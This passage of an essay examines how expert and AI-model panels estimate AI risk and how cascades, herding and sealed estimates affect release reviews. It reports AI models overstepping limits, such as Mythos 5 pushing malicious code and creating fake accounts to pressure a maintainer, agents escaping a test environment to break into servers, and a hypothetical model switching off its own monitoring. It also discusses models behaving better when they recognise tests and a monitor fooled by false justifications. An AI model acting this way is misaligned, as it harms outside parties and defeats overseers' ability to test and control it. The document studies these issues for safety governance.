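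The experts then discussed each other's estimates and reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and afterwards made a second set of estimates alone. The discussion brought out facts that some of them may not have known. For example, when they considered whether AI would draw more criminals into ransomware, someone mentioned that the LockBit gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, a barrier that better AI does not lower. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that was good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

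The published findings compare the experts with each other, not their first estimates with their second, so they don't show how much the workshop changed anyone's estimates or whether it narrowed the spread. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

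Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people with the same information should. The correlation was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. A low correlation may mean that an expert was overconfident, or that she knew something the others did not. In the second case, a chair who treated her as overconfident would lose a private signal.

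### 272 experts on 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a much larger Delphi study between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. Each expert rated only the risks she knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk she rated, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely she thought each was by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

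The experts did this once assuming that current practices would continue, and once assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

| Risk | Current practices | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
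| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Developers or states racing each other | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practices, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked the panel about the combined chance.

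Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's ratings, the anonymous written reasons, and summaries of those reasons. They could then revise their own ratings. The form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave everything unchanged. In all, 214 experts completed the three rounds.

The main results do not show how far the ratings moved between rounds or whether the spread fell. This matters because Woudenberg attributed much of the agreement in Delphi studies to pressure to conform. The spread can also fall because people with unusual views drop out. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers may be able to check.

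At the end, the experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe. They agreed more about who was vulnerable to each risk, which they rated from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. The experts reached a consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The rule may explain some of this gap, because a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur when few people chose 3.

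One of the 24 risks concerned harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale described only harm to people, institutions, property and the environment. The experts' written reasons revealed that they had interpreted the question in different ways, which their numbers alone would not have shown. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts.

### Why nobody can score these panels yet

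SaferAI's experts estimated what criminals would do with AI systems that in some cases did not yet exist. Murray and colleagues say that no verifiable data link an AI system's benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Researchers could run controlled trials of some attacks with and without AI, but they could not run them for espionage by a leading state or for AI systems that do not exist yet.

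Saeri and colleagues' forecasts run to 2030, and even then we will learn little about their accuracy from the outcomes. If the true chance of each catastrophe were 20%, a panel that forecast 20% would need about 250 independent cases to have a 98% chance of getting a better Brier score than a panel that forecast 10%. This study has 24 cases, and they are not independent.

The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. More rounds would not correct a bias that most of the panel shared from the start.

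### From an estimate to a safety threshold

AI companies have published safety thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability that trigger extra safeguards. These are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a system would add and OpenAI's on what the system can do, while Anthropic dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose translating cyber thresholds into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, this is

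attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

The harm AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how a company releases the system. Restricted access lowers the figure, and publishing the model's weights can raise it, since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

A panel could supply the numbers for this formula. The table gives an invented example.

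| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 10% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $200 million | $420 million |

Here AI adds $220 million in harm a year. If a panel overestimated both the number of attacks with AI and their chance of success by 20%, it would estimate the added harm at $405 million, which is 84% too high. If it overestimated one by 20% and underestimated the other by 20%, its estimate would be only 8% too low.

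Errors in the same direction distort a risk estimate much more than errors that offset each other. SaferAI has the same experts estimate every factor in a risk model, because estimating one factor helps them with the next. However, a mistake the experts share can then enter the calculation at every step.

Anterola and colleagues used their own illustrative values, which they say a mature version should replace with estimates from IDEA panels, incident records and tests. They found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed a threshold based on the speed of progress, so no panel would have to estimate harm.

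Even an accurate estimate of annual damage would not show whether a system had crossed a legal threshold. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An average of $220 million a year could come from thousands of small attacks or from one very large attack every few years.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe other obstacles to modelling AI risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and researchers have not agreed on what it means. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for an AI system that people use for almost anything. The paper also lists missing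 data and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

Panels also take a lot of experts' time. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who understand both AI and the relevant field. Few people understand both, so SaferAI used AI models instead of human experts to estimate the effect of AI on the other eight attacks.

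### Can AI models sit on the panel?

SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and Murray and colleagues compared its answers with those of the human panel on ransomware. The AI panel's probabilities differed from the human panel's by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total added risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI panel's. The true values are unknown, so nobody can tell which panel was closer.

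The AI panellists also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This could mean that they had good reasons to agree, or that the five expert descriptions used to create them did not produce five different views. In early experiments, a second round did not noticeably improve the AI panellists' estimates, so SaferAI used only one.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) designed a Delphi panel made up entirely of AI models. Five copies of a model each play a different expert, and another copy acts as the coordinator, summarising their estimates and reasons between rounds. They designed it because human panels can take a lot of time and labour. For example, a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, which the regulator published in 1990, took several hundred experts and several years.

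To test the panel's accuracy, the researchers needed questions with known answers. They used three benchmarks of hacking ability, hid one AI system's score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for panels made up of two different models and for guessing the average of the other systems' scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average |
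|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The models probably had not just memorized the scores, because two of the benchmarks came out after their training data ended. The panels also used the evidence they received. On Cybench, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.97 when the panel was given the names of the systems and the benchmark, and −0.22 when Lorenz and Fritz hid them. A negative correlation is not surprising here, since hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores.

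However, these tests used only one round. They show that the models can make good estimates from this kind of evidence, but not that exchanging reasons improves those estimates. Predicting a benchmark score is also easier than predicting what criminals will do. The models were overconfident too. The true score fell inside their plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

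Lorenz and Fritz then used AI panels to repeat three human studies with two rounds each. These were SaferAI's ransomware panel, an earlier SaferAI pilot described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), and a 2019 panel on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The AI panels agreed with the human panels on most quantities. They differed most from the human panels on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain.

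Two details make this agreement less impressive. The sea-level study came out before the models' training data ended, so the human panel's answers may have been in that data. And on one ransomware question, the AI and human answers became consistent only after Lorenz and Fritz noticed an ambiguity in the question, reworded it and reran the AI panel. Finding the ambiguity was useful, and reconvening human experts to fix it would have been hard. But researchers who look for a flaw in the question only when the answers disagree will tend to overstate how often the panels agree.

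### Do AI models follow each other more than people do?

Scalable Delphi gives the models a summary of the panel's answers before they revise their own, so it matters how readily they follow a group. The best evidence on this comes from a repeat of a well-known experiment originally done on people.

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided the visitors among separate "worlds". In the independent world, visitors couldn't see what others had downloaded. In the eight social worlds, they saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The first version of the experiment arranged the songs randomly, and the second listed them by number of downloads.

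Popular songs became more popular in the social worlds, and different songs became hits in different worlds, especially when the list put popular songs at the top. Good songs could still recover from a bad start, and a 2022 reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal as more people chose. These were not strict information cascades, because visitors could listen to a song before downloading it and there was no right answer. But the independent world shows what people would have chosen without seeing the counts, and real committees have no such comparison.

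Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 AI models. They created 48 new songs with an AI music generator and gave the models only the titles and lyrics. Each agent was a copy of a model with its own invented background and musical tastes. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen worlds of 720 agents each in which agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received. Eight of these sixteen worlds listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence). The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

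Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each social world's recommendations moved away from the independent ones. If song i's share of the recommendations is pᵢ in the social world and qᵢ in the independent world, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Divergence grows faster than the shares move, so the shares need not have moved nine times as far. Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets half the recommendations when agents choose independently. If one of them gets 60% in a social world, the divergence is 0.020, and if it gets 80%, the divergence is 0.193. A move of 30 percentage points instead of 10 therefore makes the divergence more than nine times as large.

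Early choices also had a lasting effect. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Under weak influence, the same was true for 12 of the 13 models, but not for people. Hashemi and colleagues found that the models' cascades were less able to correct themselves than people's.

More capable models followed the crowd less. Models that do not reason step by step before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Newer models may therefore herd less than these averages suggest, though this would need testing.

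The comparison with people is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge, because people heard music and downloaded it while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Following others in a matter of taste also isn't necessarily a mistake. A model might resist the crowd more when it has strong evidence about a technical question.

### Do groups of models discuss a problem as people do?

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 online chats between small groups of people with chats between three AI agents. All the groups worked on versions of the Wason selection task, a card puzzle with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Each person and agent answered alone before the discussion.

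Discussion raised the average score in human groups from 0.59 to 0.71 out of 1, and in AI groups by 0.02 to 0.12, depending on the models. But 48% of human groups, and between 22% and 41% of AI groups, finished with an average score below their best member's initial score.

The AI agents followed the majority more often than people did and settled on an answer sooner. When only one member of a group had initially picked a particular card, people almost always brought it up early in the discussion, whereas AI agents often never mentioned it. In a hidden profile, where each member holds a different piece of the evidence, this habit could cause the group to miss evidence it needs.

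A single correct agent often failed to persuade the others. When only one of the three agents started with the right answer, about half of the AI groups ended up with a lower average score than that agent had scored alone. Human groups in the same position did at least as badly, although there were fewer than a hundred of them. Recording private answers first was not enough to protect a correct minority, because the agents could still abandon those answers during discussion.

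Mixing different models helped the average member, but only because it produced more varied first answers. Groups of different models that began with the same answers did no better than groups of identical models. Tak and colleagues used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may handle disagreement better.

### How many judges is an AI panel worth?

The organiser of a panel of AI judges should collect each judge's first answer in a separate session, without showing it the others' answers or a running total, and keep those first answers even if a discussion follows. This is easier with AI models than with people, because a person cannot forget a colleague's opinion, while the organiser can start a new copy of a model that has never seen it. The organiser can also show the panel's answers to one copy and not to another, then compare their answers to measure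 how much the panel influenced the model.

Running copies of one model in separate sessions does not make them independent judges, because they learned from the same data and tend to share the same blind spots, whatever experts they are playing. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, five copies would give about as much information as 1.2 independent judges, and adding more copies could never raise that above 1.25. The close agreement among SaferAI's five simulated experts is not by itself a reason to be more confident in their estimates.

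Using models from different developers may help, but only if the models make different mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz found that four of the five models they tested were about equally accurate at predicting benchmark scores, but similar accuracy does not show whether the models were wrong about the same systems. An organiser could check this by giving each model questions with known answers and measuring how strongly their errors correlate.

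## Which procedures could improve decisions to release AI systems?

The developer's own staff are the first to review an AI system for release. Outside evaluators may then test it, regulators may look at the results, and rival developers watch what happens. A cascade could start wherever one of these groups sees another's conclusion but not the evidence behind it.

### Where a cascade could start

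A reviewer at a company may see that several colleagues have already signed off on a release. If she has only a mild doubt and little time to look into it, she has good reason to sign off too.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended) before it let staff use Mythos Preview more widely for agentic work. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while the company was monitoring the model's internal use. This suggests that a day is too short to find some problems, but it doesn't show that reviewers copied each other. Researchers could look for copying at the FDA because the agency publishes who voted for what and in which order. There seems to be no similar record for AI companies.

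Outside evaluators may read a developer's conclusion before they look at the evidence, and there is indirect evidence that this could mislead them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) discusses an automated monitor that Anthropic uses to check what its models do. The monitor would probably have missed one model's attack on a real target, because the model's reasoning included a false justification for the attack. A person who starts from a company's explanation could make a similar mistake.

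Companies also revise their explanations. When Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, it described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, according to Forkast. By 31 August, the company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An evaluator who had started from the July explanation might have spent most of her time on the test set-up.

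The evidence of cascades is weakest for regulators who rely on one another. Jackson and colleagues point out that the laws calling for risk assessments mostly leave the methods open. A regulator with no method of its own may therefore find it easiest to accept another authority's conclusion. This could plausibly start a cascade, but no good evidence shows that it has.

Developers may also treat a rival's release as evidence of safety. If three careful companies have released similar systems without obvious harm, a fourth may decide that its own worrying test result was a fluke.

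A company may release a system early because it takes its rivals' releases as evidence that releasing is safe, or because it fears losing customers to them. These motives are hard to distinguish from the outside, but if the company learned that its rivals had hardly tested their systems, it would hesitate in the first case and release anyway in the second. Sealed estimates and better discussions can help only in the first case. Anterola and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the second, argue that when one company adopts safety thresholds that are weaker or harder to check, others face pressure to match it. They propose a common minimum standard that outsiders can audit.

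OpenAI's safety framework considers "marginal risk", so the company's assessment of a system depends partly on what other developers have done. This can be sensible, since a second system with the same dangerous ability may add little harm. But if the first company misjudged the danger, its mistake makes later releases look more acceptable.

### How developers and outsiders review systems now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lays out the company's safety argument as a series of claims. It also covers the review before a model's internal deployment, and Claude, the company's AI model, reviews the risk assessment in it. Any reviewer, human or AI, who receives a finished assessment starts from its conclusion. A fresh copy of Claude that saw only the underlying evidence could give an estimate to compare with that conclusion.

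Some developers also let outsiders test a system before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. Because AISI published these results itself, other developers and regulators did not have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

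In the United States, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and at first had no deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to the following dates.

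| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

The commitments don't set a deadline for the auditors or specify what they should read first. The reading order matters because the accord could create a short line of decision-makers. Suppose the internal team, the auditor and the board committee judge a system in that order, and each has a signal that is correct with probability 2/3. If the team and the auditor both approve after looking at the evidence separately, the committee can put the odds that the system is safe at 4 to 1. If the auditor simply endorsed the team's conclusion, the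 odds are only 2 to 1. The committee cannot tell which happened unless the auditor recorded a judgment before reading the team's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

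An evaluator working inside a lab could examine raw test results instead of a summary. But she would also hear the staff's opinions every day, so she would need to write down her own view early.

### Two accounts of one test incident

In July 2026, AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. It gave the model a practice target and deliberately let it use the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm.

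AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. AISI (2026) described Anthropic's work as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out AISI's investigation, wrote that they had worked closely with Anthropic and that both groups had shared and discussed their findings.

Both groups had good reasons for this, since they needed the same transcripts and each could explain things that the other might misread. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the two accounts together would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

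According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the accounts agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but differed on why newer models behaved better. AISI had put eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for three later Anthropic models.

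Better training could explain the drop, but the later models were also much more likely to recognise that they were in an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

This disagreement matters more for a release decision than what the accounts agree on. A reviewer who saw only the attack rates would think the newer models much safer, but would be less sure after learning how often they recognised the test. The two groups still disagreed after sharing their findings, which is reassuring because it suggests that neither had simply adopted the other's view.

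AISI and Anthropic could have kept the benefits of cooperation and learned more from their agreement if each had studied the transcripts alone and sent its conclusions to a third party before the two compared them. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for further review. METR cannot make that review fully blind now that both accounts are public, but it could first ask someone who has read neither account to classify the transcripts.

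### Five private estimates

Private estimates can add to a company's own review. Suppose a developer asks five reviewers to estimate the chance that a system will cause serious harm, and will release it only if the group's estimate is below 10%. Each reviewer writes down a private estimate before they meet.

| Reviewer | Private estimate | Estimate in a spoken round |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2% | 2% |
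| Ben | 3% | 3% |
| Cleo | 4% | 4% |
| Dev | 5% | 5% |
| Eli | 20% | 9% |
| Average | 6.8% | 4.6% |

The last column shows what might happen if they instead gave their estimates aloud, in this order. Before Eli speaks, he hears four low estimates that average 3.5%. He wonders whether he has missed something and moves two-thirds of the way towards them. Everyone is now below 10%, and the minutes contain no sign that Eli started at twice the limit.

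The sealed record preserves Eli's estimate of 20%, but averaging the sealed estimates would still lead to a release. The average is 6.8% and the median is 4%. The right response depends on why Eli's estimate is so high, and nobody can learn that from the numbers alone.

Eli may have misread the question, perhaps by including minor harms. If he corrects his estimate to 3.5%, the group's average falls to 3.5%. Or he may have seen the same evidence as everyone else and judged it more severely. The others might then keep their estimates, and the 6.8% average would reasonably summarize an honest disagreement.

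But suppose Eli has read a log that nobody else has seen, which shows the model switching off its own monitoring during a long task. Without the log, he would have said about 3.4%, so the log multiplied his odds by seven. If the others read it, agree that it is genuine and give it the same weight, their estimates rise to 12%, 18%, 23% and 27%. The group's average is then 20%, and the system fails the test.

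The chair should therefore ask Eli for his reasons before anyone defends a low estimate. She can do this without announcing the other numbers. Once the group has examined his evidence, everyone can estimate again in private, as in the IDEA protocol.

An unusually high estimate is a good reason to investigate, but not to stop a release automatically. Letting the highest estimate decide would be simpler, but it would give every reviewer a veto. If each of the five reviewers independently had a 5% chance of wrongly giving a very high estimate, 23% of safe systems would be blocked.

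### Which remedies suit release reviews

Whether a remedy suits release decisions depends on whether the reviewers have different evidence, whether anyone can score their judgments, whether dissenters are protected, and whether the reviewers may share what they find.

| Remedy | What it depends on most | Fit with release reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | Knowing whose evidence is best | Weak among colleagues, better between organisations |
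| Sealed judgments | Different evidence | Good |
| Rewards for accuracy | Outcomes that someone can score | Good for test results, poor for disasters |
| Dissent channels | Protection from reprisals | Uncertain |
| Shared evidence | Permission to share it | Good for incidents, limited by security and law |

**Speaking order.** A rule that the most junior person speaks first is hard to apply when a cybersecurity specialist, a biologist and an alignment researcher review the same system, because each may have the best evidence about a different danger. The order in which organisations form their views is easier to control. An auditor can examine the test results before reading the developer's conclusion, with little extra work or expense for either side.

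**Sealed judgments** require neither a known outcome nor permission to publish anything. They are more useful when reviewers have different evidence, and in AI testing the evidence can differ a great deal, for example when one reviewer sees a model's answers and another sees its actions. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues resumed Mythos 5's task in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to its notes to indicate that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

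A reviewer who interviewed the model and one who watched it work could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, each with good evidence. If the first had announced her conclusion before the second recorded one, the company might have lost the second reviewer's more important finding.

Reviewers who rely on the same tests have much less independent information to combine. In four earlier incidents, Anthropic's models gained access to real systems during tests that one outside partner had built. The models had an internet connection that they were not supposed to have. If several reviewers had based their estimates on those tests, recording the estimates separately would not have exposed the error.

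**Rewards for accuracy** are hard to apply to forecasts of disasters, because disasters are too rare for anyone to score the forecasts reliably. And when a forecast stops a release, nobody learns whether it was right, as with a rejected drug.

Reviewers can instead forecast outcomes that someone will check soon, whatever the company decides. Suppose that before AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, one reviewer had given a 10% chance that it would attack more often than its predecessor, and another had given a 60% chance. It did attack more often, so their Brier penalties would have been 0.81 and 0.16. Reviewers could also forecast what staff will find in the first month of monitored internal use, since that is when the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview was discovered.

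These scores are only a partial substitute for the truth. Astra usually reasoned that its test environment was fake, so AISI could not be sure the model would behave the same way in reality. A reviewer might also become good at predicting test results without understanding the larger danger. The scores would be most useful for deciding whose concerns to examine first. A company could easily cancel out their effect by rewarding its reviewers for launching on time.

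**Dissent channels.** In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

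The researchers disputed this. Korbak said the company had told him that the reason was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

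The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to punish serious breaches of confidentiality, and concern about safety does not excuse every disclosure. But colleagues who can't tell what the offence was may tell evaluators less, even if the company acted fairly. The researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

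Clearer rules could reduce this problem. Anthropic says its agreement with METR for a review of Anthropic's own incidents gives METR broad access for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and lets staff share confidential information with METR. Under a rule like this, employees know in advance that they may answer an evaluator's questions, though they may not feel safe doing so, as the nuclear regulator's experience with formal dissent shows. A company could also give the sealed estimates to someone outside the product team, such as the board committee described in the accord, so that a reviewer's manager cannot see who objected.

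**Shared evidence.** When one company discloses an incident, it can help another find similar incidents of its own. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that this prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, where it found three cases of models breaking into real systems. Anthropic published them on 30 July.

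Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

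Anthropic learned where to look from OpenAI's disclosure, and found a gap in its own search while preparing for an outside review. A rival's release doesn't help in this way, because it shows only that the rival thought its system was safe enough. The actions of two companies in one unusual summer don't prove that disclosure generally works, but they suggest that reports of failures are especially worth sharing.

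Antitrust law may limit how closely rivals can cooperate. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

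Companies can share a lot of evidence without agreeing on when to release their systems. Each can publish reports of its own incidents or send its test results to the same independent evaluator. Sharing evidence in these ways should be easier to defend in court than a joint decision to delay a release, although companies may still want guidance before they exchange unpublished results directly.

### Delay, leaks, security and box-ticking

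These procedures would delay a release by different amounts, and developers may object to any delay that could lose them customers. Private estimates add little delay, because a reviewer who has already studied a system can write down a probability and her main reasons in under an hour. A full risk model takes much longer, and SaferAI's took up to a month. A company could collect private estimates for every major release and commission a full panel only when those estimates are high or far apart. It could also release a system in stages and repeat the estimates at each stage, as new evidence comes in.

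Written estimates may also leak, and lawyers might demand them after an accident. A headline that a reviewer saw a 20% chance of serious harm would embarrass the company. Reviewers who expect such exposure may write lower numbers or give none. The company can store names separately from the estimates and limit who sees both, but it cannot promise that a court will never ask for them. Some exposure is hard to avoid if the record is to be useful, because investigators need to know what the company knew when it released the system.

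Security is a more serious obstacle to sharing evidence. Details of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation read sensitive transcripts in full, while a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI also published how often each model attacked, and short extracts from the models' reasoning with identifying details removed. Most outsiders must still rely on the few who saw everything, so it helps if those few come from more than one organisation and record their conclusions before comparing them.

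The procedures could also become a formality. A company could meet the accord's December deadline by hiring an auditor who never finishes an audit. Reviewers could copy the estimates from the last review, or agree on a number before writing down their estimates.

An auditor could check whether the reviewers' first estimates ever differ, whether an unusually high one leads to further tests, and whether any release has changed as a result. If five specialists with different evidence always write the same number, they are probably not giving their private views. The company could also test the process by giving reviewers the file on an older model whose failure they have not heard about, and including the warning sign in only one reviewer's copy. If that reviewer spots the problem but the group still approves the model, the company has found a fault in its procedure without putting anyone at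 risk.
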